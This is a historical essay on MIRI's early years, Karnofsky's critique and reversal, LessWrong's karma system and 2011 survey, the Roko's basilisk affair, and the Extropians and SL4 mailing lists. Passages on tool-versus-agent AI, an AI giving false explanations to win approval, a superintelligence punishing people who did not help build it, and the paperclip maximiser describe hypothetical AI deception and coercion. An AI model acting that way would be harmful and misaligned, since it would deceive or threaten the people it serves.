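In November 2011, within hours of becoming director, Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong. A user called quartz asked how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and said that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently told the Summit that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. Quartz argued that if so, AI researchers should be able to recognise good work from the institute, but they weren't.

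James Miller, who taught economics at Smith College, replied that he was an academic and did believe it. Others named Chalmers, who had called the decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute hadn't presented it to philosophers. They also named a philosopher whose dissertation credited *Creating Friendly AI* alongside Mill and Rawls. Almost all of these endorsements came from philosophers and economists, but Quartz had asked about people in AI and machine learning.

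Muehlhauser first took the question to be about journals, a subject on which he had changed his mind. In March 2011, as an outsider, he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals for the sake of its credibility. After moving to California, he came to think this was usually a waste of time, because more people read Yudkowsky's posts and Bostrom's preprints than read the journals, reviewers disliked anything that sounded weird, and publication took from four months to two years. He preferred the example of the Polymath Project. The mathematician Tim Gowers had posted an unsolved problem on his blog, and 27 people solved it and a harder one in 37 days, using 800 comments. Muehlhauser said the institute had already done something similar when Yudkowsky posted problems in decision theory and LessWrong readers worked on them.

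The comparison with Gowers is too generous to the institute. Gowers began with a precise problem whose answer any competent mathematician could check, while the institute was still trying to write its problems down. Muehlhauser himself estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written" because the thinking was done but nobody was free to write it up. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge that thinking.

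What quartz really wanted was a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, fit to stand beside the standard works on computation and information theory. Muehlhauser wanted one too, so long as it didn't teach anyone to build a dangerous machine. Under the video another reader pressed the point: if the institute was so focused on solving problems, "where is the progress?" Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, agreed that it had to publish more. Somebody else predicted that it would judge most real progress too dangerous to release. The first reader saw the trap in this, because an institute that keeps its best work secret looks exactly like one that has none. (Much of the rest of the thread was a quarrel over whether the staff should say "the" before "Singularity Institute".)

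Muehlhauser (January 2012) conceded in *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director* that "visible return on investment has been a problem". He blamed the choice of projects and promised more papers and the first comprehensive outline of open problems.

### Karnofsky's objections and the replies

The most thorough outside criticism appeared in May 2012, in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking him about the institute. He told them not to give to it. He thought that its argument was wrong, that its approach might even increase the danger, and that it showed many signs of being an ineffective organisation.

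Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had designed a Friendly AI, written an apparently airtight argument that the design was safe, and had a hundred of the world's cleverest and most experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, about cryptography, where even after decades of practice experts still discovered that a scheme's security proof was wrong, or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. By the institute's own account, a small error in an AI's goals would be fatal, and there would be no chance to test the theory first.

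Karnofsky also thought there was a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out many routes, scores them and shows you the best, and you decide whether to drive it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting. A tool has no reason to deceive anyone because it isn't trying to bring anything about, and a very intelligent one could help people work out how to make an agent safe. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on this and seemed to assume that an advanced AI would be an agent.

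Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific. Ordinary software might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written at the time would be useless, like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant.

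Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but argued that not trying was worse unless there was a safer alternative. Much of the case therefore depended on whether tools were that alternative. Yudkowsky argued that a tool looks safe mainly because we describe it in English. Google Maps can score routes because its programmers know what a route is. No one can list every possible action for an open-ended problem, so the program has to search cleverly, perhaps inventing new methods. It took researchers some thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, and a machine that could beat such results would have to do original research and write its own code.

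Explaining the answer is no easier. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check by hand that it works, so the programmers have to specify what a good explanation is. If they score explanations by how much people like the outcome, the highest-scoring one may be false. Yudkowsky argued that specifying such things safely takes the same skills as making an agent Friendly, and the institute existed to gather people with those skills. He also rejected the charge of neglect, arguing that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good hadn't thought of tools as the obvious solution either, and that each of the institute's critics had a different solution they considered obvious and thought it foolish to ignore.

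This is a good reply to the claim that tools make safety work unnecessary, but it doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and Karnofsky hadn't said tools were harmless. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this. He wrote that a team that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be needed to stop it. He seems to have had the stronger argument on that point, though nobody had worked out what the security measures would be.

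The second half of Karnofsky's assessment was about the organisation, and here Muehlhauser conceded a good deal:

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| Few impressive endorsements; Thiel and Kurzweil gave support but seemed to disagree with the central argument | Generally true, and the institute hadn't tried hard to get them; the leading AI textbook did discuss its work |
| No clear measures by which to judge success | Test itself where possible, but thirty-year forecasts give no quick feedback |
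| Staff thought themselves unusually rational, without achievements to show for it | They had often overestimated themselves; but rationality only weakly predicts success |
| Most effort went on things other than AI theory | A research team needs a few million dollars a year and suitable people, so building a movement came first |
| Thieves took $118,803 in 2009, over a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget | Two former employees did it; courts had ordered full repayment, several thousand dollars had come back, and three staff now checked the accounts |

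Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning but wasn't impressed by them as evidence of rationality. He compared them to enjoyable essays about basketball, which don't show that the writer can play.

Some supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this argument, as did the institute's leaders, who thought the chance wasn't tiny. He advised anyone set on reducing existential risk to put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. He thought withholding the money might help the institute more than giving it, because the institute would have to improve. Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding the money needn't follow the donor's wishes, and that reforming the institute would be easier than building another. Two readers responded to the post by giving the institute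 $3,000 and $1,100.

### How Karnofsky's view changed

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, withdrew much of this. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He gave his reasons at length in its *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important subject must have experts somewhere, and that if none of them endorsed the institute, they probably knew a strong argument against it. His best guess was that the argument had to do with tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that most of them had no such argument and were just uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

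Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because it seemed close to what the institute had been arguing for years. Instead it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Nobody in the field used Karnofsky's argument about tools. He also came to think that newer machine-learning methods might make agents easier to build than tools, and make it very hard to see how a program reaches its answers.

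He changed his mind about the danger much more than about the institute's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review the institute's recent work. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year but still gave $500,000, partly because the institute had raised the problem when hardly anyone else was discussing it, and partly because the reviewers might be wrong.

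In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half its budget. One outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of the institute's work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The other advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it was now betting on a small chance of something extremely valuable. This was closer to the case Karnofsky had resisted in 2012, though he would presumably say the chance was no longer negligible. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in 2019 and made its next general grant, of $7,703,750, in 2020.

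Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), and Karnofsky works at the AI company Anthropic. The podcast Clearer Thinking says he designs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. In late 2025 the institute held its first public fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised about $3.4 million from some 350 donors and a matching grant, a little over half of the $6 million target.

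### December 2012: the Summit and the training leave

By the end of 2012 the institute had given up the Summit and its rationality training, the two activities through which most outsiders met it. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught courses on new technology, had acquired the Summit. The institute would help produce the Summit in some later years and would change its own name to avoid confusion. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so it couldn't pay for running costs. The Center for Applied Rationality, which the staff had spent a year planning as "Rationality Org", took over the training.

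Muehlhauser called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". For twelve years, he wrote, the institute had largely concentrated on building a movement, and there were now enough supporters and potential researchers to begin the real work. (This fits badly with the account that MIRI (2025) gives of its own history, in which technical research was the main focus from 2000 until about 2022.)

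The new programme had already started on a small scale. In November, Yudkowsky and three others spent a week at the Berkeley office working on a single problem in Friendly AI mathematics, and thought they had found enough for one to three papers. In December the institute gave a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe AI design at the conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. The winner was Bill Hibbard, who had sent his criticisms of Yudkowsky's draft chapters to four mailing lists in 2006. He and three mathematicians now became research associates. It was still possible to become one in 2013, but the role suited people who could do the mathematics. Everyone else who wanted to take part had to do so mainly on LessWrong.

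## Joining the discussion: Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Anyone could register on LessWrong and start commenting, with no need for a degree, an invitation or travel. That made it the main open forum for existential risk in 2011, although its official subject was human rationality. It continued a conversation that had begun in 2006 on another site, Overcoming Bias, where LessWrong's founder and many of its regulars had started debating one another.

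### Overcoming Bias, 2006 to 2009

Robin Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias, was an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. In a short autobiography, he attributed the blog to getting tenure in 2005. He thought US senators had helped him get it by denouncing one of his projects, the Policy Analysis Market, because his colleagues liked that. He began blogging in November 2006, around the time he became a research associate at FHI.

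The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* dates the first posts to 20 November, and one of them explained how to join. Three days later another blogger announced the launch in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describing the site as a public forum and part of FHI. The theme was that overconfidence and wishful thinking distort people's beliefs, and that people tend to think, wrongly, that they have already corrected for this. The *Timeline of the rationality community* gives 21 names from an early list of contributors, including several economists and philosophers with no obvious interest in human extinction. As a sponsor, FHI mostly lent its name. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, none of the blog's supporting organisations paid anyone to write.

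A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but most of the posts came from Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007, partly to see whether a deadline would make him write faster. On his page about the blog, *Overcoming Bias* (2008, later updated), he called the experiment a "smashing success" and put his readership at about 250,000 page views a month. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion at length on the blog. Yudkowsky thought one machine might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected progress to stay spread across many competitors.

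By 2011, Overcoming Bias was Hanson's personal blog. Outsiders could still comment, but the rules suited short remarks better than long arguments. Under the surviving version, which dates from 2013 or later, comments should be fewer than 500 words, and no one's name should appear more than twice among the ten latest comments.

### LessWrong and the ban on AI

Yudkowsky first planned for readers to post and vote on LessWrong, and for the editors to move the best posts to Overcoming Bias, the older blog, which would serve as the front page. One reader asked how he would avoid "the downward drag of democracy", and another thought the name suggested posts that were better than average but still wrong. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom revised the plan before the test version opened on 26 February 2009, and LessWrong became a separate site with its own front page.

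From the start until the end of April 2009, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) on LessWrong, even though he worked at the Singularity Institute. He did so because Overcoming Bias had covered little else in the previous months, and he wanted to prevent "topic drift" while the new community was forming. If the first few hundred users came to argue about AI, the site would probably never be about anything else. According to LessWrong's wiki, users began calling these subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes referred to "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

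The ban affected conversations that had nothing to do with recruiting for the institute. In a thread where users confessed their most unpopular opinions, one listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, including his belief that large-scale brain simulation would fail. Another user told him the topic was closed until May. Someone else asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about a being that predicts your choice before you make it, because that being was usually a superintelligence. Several people wanted a sister site where AI would be allowed. The ban didn't cover existential risk in general, so a post on engineered plagues or nuclear war would have been allowed.

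On 5 March 2009, a user commenting on Yudkowsky's *Posting now enabled* (2009) asked whether posts had to be about rationality or could apply it to another subject. Yudkowsky called the second option "a dangerous path to go down, at least for now", but he didn't forbid it. He suggested that the further a post strayed from rationality, the more enlightenment readers should demand from it and the readier they should be to vote it down. A writer on nuclear war would therefore have done well to include a general lesson about reasoning.

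This changed after the ban ran out. By August 2010 a reader was complaining that too little of the new material was about rationality and too much was about a few pet subjects, such as AI, evolutionary psychology and cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them). Another user replied that these subjects are good practice, because people dismiss them for sounding absurd, and learning not to do that is part of thinking well. The first reader answered that it would be better to practise on ideas that sound absurd but, unlike the singularity, have plenty of data behind them. The other user agreed, and this seems right as a point about teaching, but the objection wouldn't have bothered anyone who had come to LessWrong to read about AI.

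### How karma worked

LessWrong ran on software adapted from Reddit, the link-sharing site, and readers could vote every post and comment up or down. A user's karma was the running total of votes they received. Yudkowsky (2009) set out the rules in *About Less Wrong*, and he and others later revised them. By 2011 the site had a main blog and a discussion area for topics that weren't ready or suitable for the blog.

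| | Discussion area | Main blog |
|---|---|---|
| Karma needed to publish a post | 2 | 20 |
| Effect of each vote on a post | 1 point up or down | 10 points up or down |
| Effect of each vote on a comment | 1 point up or down | 1 point up or down |

Suppose a woman who is worried about engineered pandemics joins LessWrong in the autumn of 2011. She has 0 karma, so she can comment but not post. She introduces herself in the thread for newcomers and gets three upvotes, which bring her karma to 3 and let her post in the discussion area. She posts a summary of the *Risk Analysis* paper on anthropic shadow. It gets eleven upvotes and two downvotes, raising her karma by 9 to 12. Over the next few weeks, her comments on other people's posts earn 8 more points, and at 20 she can publish on the main blog.

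Her first main post, on why laboratories underestimate accidents, gets nine upvotes and four downvotes. The net five votes count tenfold, raising her karma from 20 to 70. If the votes had been reversed, she would have lost 50 points and dropped to −30. She then couldn't have posted anywhere until her comments had earned 32 points, or on the main blog until they had earned 50. In the discussion area she would have lost only 5 points, so a cautious newcomer had good reason to stay there.

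Editors chose which main posts to promote to the front page, looking for new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. Casual visitors saw mainly these promoted posts, while regulars read everything.

Downvotes had a limit too. A user could cast at most four for each point of karma, so our newcomer with 20 points could cast 80 in all, and someone who never commented could cast none. This made it harder for a troll to open an account and bury everything he disliked. Most readers had to click to see comments that fell to −3. Yudkowsky advised people who kept getting downvotes to "take the hint" and change their approach or go elsewhere, and warned that moderators might otherwise delete their comments.

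In the first weeks, every comment began with an automatic upvote from its own writer, so a person could reach 20 points by commenting twenty times. One user with 19 points asked in a comment what would happen if people thought he was gaming the system, then watched the comment's score move between +1 and −2. Yudkowsky announced a fix on 8 April 2009, in *Zero-based karma coming through* (2009). Points were still easy to get at times. During the November 2011 survey, the organiser promised an upvote to anyone who commented that they had taken it, and some long-time readers opened accounts to do so.

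Karma measured what other users liked, which wasn't always what was most useful. One user sorted his own comments by score and found that jokes about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story earned around 20 points, while technical corrections earned about one, though he admitted he might be exaggerating slightly. Others worried that people would vote down whatever they disagreed with. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, Yudkowsky took the opposite view. He had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little, and on LessWrong the voters were the moderators. He bet that when users wanted to vote down a comment that seemed poor, but hesitated for fear of being accused of groupthink or censorship, they were right about the comment nine times out of ten.

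He gave no data for the nine-in-ten figure. The policy probably kept out a lot of noise, but voters couldn't easily tell a bad comment from a good one in an unfamiliar style. The site made this worse in 2012, when it began deducting five points from anyone who replied to a comment that had fallen to −3. Critics pointed out that a newcomer who had made an honest mistake would now have trouble finding anyone willing to explain it.

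### Who read LessWrong in 2011

The best evidence about the readership comes from a survey by Yvain, a regular who later blogged as Scott Alexander. His *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports 1,090 respondents, over six times as many as in 2009. Only 519 of them had certainly posted something, since 165 reported zero karma and 406 gave no figure.

The respondents were 89% male and 86% white. Their average age was 27, and 43% were students. About a third worked in or studied computing, but only 43 people (3.9%) were involved in AI and 39 were philosophers. Sixty-five had a doctorate. They spent a median of 15 minutes a day on the site, and 231 had been to a LessWrong meetup. More than a quarter had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, 18% had come from the Harry Potter story, and one person had heard of the site in a class.

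Yvain also asked them which possible existential risk they feared most:

| Risk | Votes | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% |
| Ecological collapse | 145 | 13.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% |
| Asteroid impact | 46 | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% |

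Five out of six respondents chose something other than AI, although the site's founder had devoted his career to it. The gap between first and second place was only fourteen votes, which could easily be chance even in a random sample. The two kinds of pandemic combined have a clearer lead, with 26% of respondents, but that also shows how much the order depends on how Yvain divided the list. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had put first in 2002, tied for last.

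The respondents also estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The median answer was 80%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 50% to 90%. LessWrong's readers were, if anything, more hopeful than FHI's conference guests, who in 2008 had put the chance of extinction at 19%. The readers' median answer implied a similar 20% chance of catastrophe, but a catastrophe that kills 90% of people is more likely than one that kills everybody.

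Neither question matches Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A plague that killed 95% of people would count in the survey even if the survivors recovered, but it wouldn't meet his definition. A stable world dictatorship that kept humanity from ever developing further would meet it, yet the survey would exclude that outcome if hardly anyone died. So the 20% is an estimate of the chance of mass death this century, and it could be higher or lower than the same people's estimate of existential risk.

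In the comments, one reader combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into a single score for commitment, and compared it with the answers of 822 respondents. More committed respondents were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the top risk, thought a catastrophe more likely and expected the singularity sooner. All these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

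Reading Yudkowsky's essays for years may have persuaded people that AI was dangerous, or people who already thought so may have been the ones who stayed. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The respondents were also people who saw the announcement and chose to answer a long list of questions, not a random sample, so the percentages may describe only them. Yvain was encouraged that most of the probability estimates were within a point or two of those from 2009, despite the much larger sample. That makes a fluke less likely, but the same kind of person may have volunteered both times.

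### "Read the Sequences"

Newcomers had to meet few requirements to post, but regulars expected them to know the site's earlier material. LessWrong's old *About Less Wrong* page warned that the site made "heavy use of previously introduced topics" and highly recommended the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays from his years of daily blogging. He wrote them to build on one another and published a graph of their dependencies. Someone who wanted to dispute one step in the argument about AI might therefore find that it depended on a dozen earlier posts about words, evidence or evolution.

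One critic complained in 2010 that people who tried to argue were told to "read the Sequences", and that those who still disagreed afterwards were often considered too stupid to understand them. Another user replied that nobody had ever claimed the Sequences were infallible and that intelligent disagreement was generally well received.

The survey suggests that most people ignored the advice. Only 253 respondents (23%) had read nearly all the Sequences, while 323 (30%) had at most glanced at them. A person could clearly belong to LessWrong without having read them, but winning an argument about AI there was harder, because the regulars most likely to take part had also read the most. It is reasonable to expect people to know what others have already said, but an AI researcher with one good objection was unlikely to read almost two years of daily posts before making it.

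### The deleted thought experiment

On 23 July 2010 a well-known user called Roko posted an argument that people later named Roko's basilisk. In the argument, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in the past to have helped build it. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who knew it might one day exist and didn't help. The threat would only work on people who had heard of it, so by this argument, reading the post put the reader in danger.

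Roko's argument has a serious gap, because by the time such a machine existed, the past would be fixed and the machine would gain nothing by punishing anyone. The argument works only if the machine would carry out threats it never made, against people who couldn't check whether it would. The institute's work on decision theory dealt with agents that predict one another's choices, so some readers took this possibility more seriously than an outsider would.

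Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it because he thought the idea might be an information hazard, something that does harm just by being known. The ban lasted five years. Roko left the site. Some readers reportedly panicked, though later accounts dismissed those reports as exaggerated.

One LessWrong user threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001% if anyone censored a post or comment. Seven weeks later Yudkowsky deleted one, and the user reported that twenty minutes afterwards the risk had gone up by that amount, "to the best of my estimation". Nobody could check whether he had done anything. Given the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's paper, an increase of that size would mean a loss of ten billion expected lives.

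A defender of the ban said that if Roko's argument was false, it didn't deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. Another user replied that LessWrong was full of false claims that everyone was free to read, and that the ban also covered discussions of why the argument was false. The second point is stronger, because a reader who had already seen the post and was frightened by it couldn't find a refutation on LessWrong, where most of the people best able to write one were.

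The deletion also did a lot of damage to the site's reputation, at least among the people who discussed it that August. One fairly new commenter called it an extreme public-relations disaster, and thought that a stranger who knew only about the affair would be irrational not to conclude that the site was some kind of cult. A longer-standing reader said the affair had lowered his estimate of the Singularity Institute's chances and made him seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. The ban also became the main reason people heard about the idea, which Yudkowsky had meant to prevent.

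### Public relations and the charge of insularity

Those comments appeared under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a graduate student in pure mathematics. He argued that people who make incredible claims about existential risk can increase it. Listeners who find a claim absurd reject it and come to think a little worse of the speaker's whole subject, and they may avoid the subject later so that nobody associates them with cranks. His main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up.

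The student had met many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky and didn't believe him. He thought they were now less interested in existential risk than if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. He concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute probably did net harm, and he advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute they would give once its staff were more careful. Karnofsky gave similar advice two years later.

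He reported two responses from the institute. Carl Shulman accepted that its staff had put some people off, but thought they had increased interest in the subject overall. The student understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of use, but said he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him. Some readers found Vassar's position sensible. Others pointed out that many people with money and influence aren't especially rational, and that their help would still reduce the risk.

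Shulman's reply is hard to assess because nobody had counted the people the institute had attracted or repelled. The student's evidence came from conversations with mathematicians. Vassar's reply, if it was his, looks like a mistake even on his own terms, because a busy person who stops listening after one wild claim is using a rough filter that usually works. In February 2014 the student wrote in a note at the top of the post that he still thought his concerns were legitimate, but that he had based them on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute and they no longer applied to it.

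In the same thread, one user tested LessWrong against two published checklists for identifying cults and concluded that it was probably a cult. He cited the Sequences, the hostility to religion, Yudkowsky's belief in his own special mission and the advice to sign up for cryonics. Another user applied the same checklists and found that two to four of the six items on the first matched, only one of them strongly, and that none on the second matched strongly. He pointed out that most people on the site weren't signed up for cryonics and argued openly about whether it was a good idea. In the next year's survey, only 47 people, or 4.3%, were signed up.

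The second user also offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's pay was far above that of researchers at similar nonprofits. Somebody found in the tax filing that the institute had paid him $88,610 in 2008, when the median income in the Californian town where he lived was $69,000. That didn't settle the bet, which was about other researchers, but it hardly suggests that he was getting rich.

The charge that LessWrong was insular is milder than the charge that it was a cult, and more plausible. RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience and cranks, opened a page on the forum in May 2010. A later copy of that page, *LessWrong*, describes a blog based on Yudkowsky's ideas, many of whose members share his interests in transhumanism, AI, the singularity and cryonics. The charge is also supported by the fact that people were expected to read the Sequences, that the forum had a private vocabulary,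 and that many members were young male programmers. Defenders usually said that critics got a hearing. One commenter observed in 2010 that once one person began to criticise the site, others came "out of the woodwork" to join in. Another user replied that cults can have critics too. But few cults let critics post on the group's own website and earn points for it, and when Karnofsky finished his long case against the Singularity Institute in 2012, he posted it only on LessWrong.

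## Using the mailing lists: Extropians and SL4

Many of LessWrong's regulars had argued with one another on email lists for years before the forum opened. Two of those lists still existed in early 2011. The successor to Extropians was busy, but its members mostly discussed topics other than existential risk. Yudkowsky had started SL4 to discuss superintelligent AI, but hardly anyone posted there any more. A newcomer had little reason to join either list. Reading the public archives was more useful, because several of the arguments on LessWrong had started there.

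### The Extropians

The Extropians were transhumanists who thought technology could keep improving human life without limit. They took their name from "extropy", a word Tom Bell coined in 1988. The Extropy Institute's *Support our future* explains it as a symbol of continued progress, reflecting a system's intelligence, order and "drive for improvement". In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) described them in the British newspaper the *Observer* as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". They hoped to live forever and travel through space, and as libertarians they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. One member, known as Jay Prime Positive, discussed the body he would like after uploading his mind to a computer. According to *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the movement, members had their own handshake and sometimes came to events dressed as space colonists.

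The movement's organisation was the Extropy Institute. In *ANNOUNCE*, Vita-More (2006) credits Bell and Max More with founding it in 1990, while *The Subculture* also names the futurist FM-2030 as a founder. The institute published a journal, held five conferences and ran the email list, which became its best-known product. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an online archive, covers about 256,000 messages sent over 20 years to this list and the one that later replaced it. About 2,000 authors wrote some 130,000 of these on the original list over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 a day.

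Members wrote about life extension, cryonics, nanotechnology, privacy, markets, AI and whatever was in the news. Subject lines from one stretch of 2000 include the Kosovo war, attacks on dietary supplements, life on Mars and the F-15 fighter. An interest in privacy and markets led some members to work on electronic money. More recalled in a comment for Roots of Progress that Hal Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. *A double feature on the extropians* describes Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo only as the likely candidates for its creator.

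Existential risk was one of these subjects, and people who expected an enormous future had reason to worry about losing it. *A double feature* describes going through the archive and being "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk had already taken place in 1996. One reason, according to *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), by a man who administered the list in 1996, is that technically and philosophically able people with different assumptions tested one another's ideas. He presents his own philosophy as a continuation of the movement, so he isn't a neutral witness.

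The institute closed in May 2006. Natasha Vita-More, its president, told members that the board had voted unanimously to close because it considered the mission "essentially completed". A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, repeated this but also mentioned "little financial support". A supporter argued in Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* that the institute had really ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that it wouldn't expand. These accounts are compatible, but the official one doesn't mention the lack of funding.

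The list didn't depend on the institute and outlived it. By one member's account, the original list had technical trouble some years earlier and its members moved to a new platform, where it became known as extropy-chat. *2011 June* (2011), the list's archive for that month, begins with five messages sent in under three hours. The first promotes a volunteer project to develop anti-ageing treatments outside the United States, beyond its drug regulator's reach. Two are about whether somebody had hacked a politician's Twitter account. In the other two, a libertarian argues that private roads failed in nineteenth-century England because people wouldn't pay the tolls, and that the government should abolish food stamps. People could still discuss ageing or politics with transhumanists on the list, but none of these five messages is about extinction.

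### SL4 and the shock levels

Yudkowsky had wanted a narrower list since the 1990s. He wrote that Extropians, at its best, was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But in *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) also relayed three complaints: members said too little about what to do now, nobody in the discussions had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. His remedy was a list called Singularitarians, for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He approved each member himself and expected to lower the standards for interested millionaires. He banned debate about whether the singularity was desirable and sent people who wanted to discuss ethics back to Extropians.

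Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, also found the older list noisy. On 5 February he asked whether there was a version of Extropians without the "area 51 debutantes". The first message on SL4 went out the next day.

SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised for how advanced a future a person can contemplate calmly. Level zero is the technology most people already live with, and level four is superhuman intelligence and the end of life as we know it. The Foresight Institute suggested that you have probably picked your level correctly if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used the scale backwards, to describe what fascinated people rather than what no longer shocked them. He put New Agers at about minus three, for example, because pyramids could still impress them.

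The scale doesn't measure belief. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a LessWrong discussion, a former singularitarian said he could comfortably discuss any scenario, however wild, without thinking it would happen. SL4 was therefore open in principle to people who doubted that superintelligence was coming, if they already understood the idea.

Extinction came up almost immediately. In March 2000 a subscriber called Patrick forwarded a newspaper report that Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy was worried about things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs and tiny machines, because one malicious person might release them and nobody could recall them. Three weeks later the head of a software company replied that the answer was to build human social traits into automated systems.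 He gave the working example of a voicemail service about as competent as a high-school intern.

SL4's rules were meant to discourage replies like that. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. The list's written policy told newcomers to read for a week before posting and never to go back over the basics. It justified careful editing by calculating that, with about 200 readers in September 2002, a minute spent saving each reader two seconds would save nearly seven minutes in total. The policy quoted a member who thought a moderator should be a sheepdog herding the strays, not a sniper picking them off, but it adopted the sniper as its model.

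An early member recalls that the main subject was artificial general intelligence, and that people argued about whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky, who had already changed his own mind, said it would be dangerous and eventually convinced the member. In 1999 Yudkowsky had wanted the singularity as fast as possible. By December 2004, when he admitted on SL4 that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, he put human survival before everything else.

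### From a list message to a book: the paperclips

Readers can follow some arguments from the lists over many years. In 1998 Hanson told the Extropians that progress in AI seemed to need lots of little insights, while Yudkowsky expected a few big ones. They took up much the same dispute on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the renamed Singularity Institute later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

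The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, has a more complicated history. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips because they carry no emotional weight and nobody is likely to build such a machine. It illustrates that a powerful AI could have goals completely alien to ours and destroy us as a side effect.

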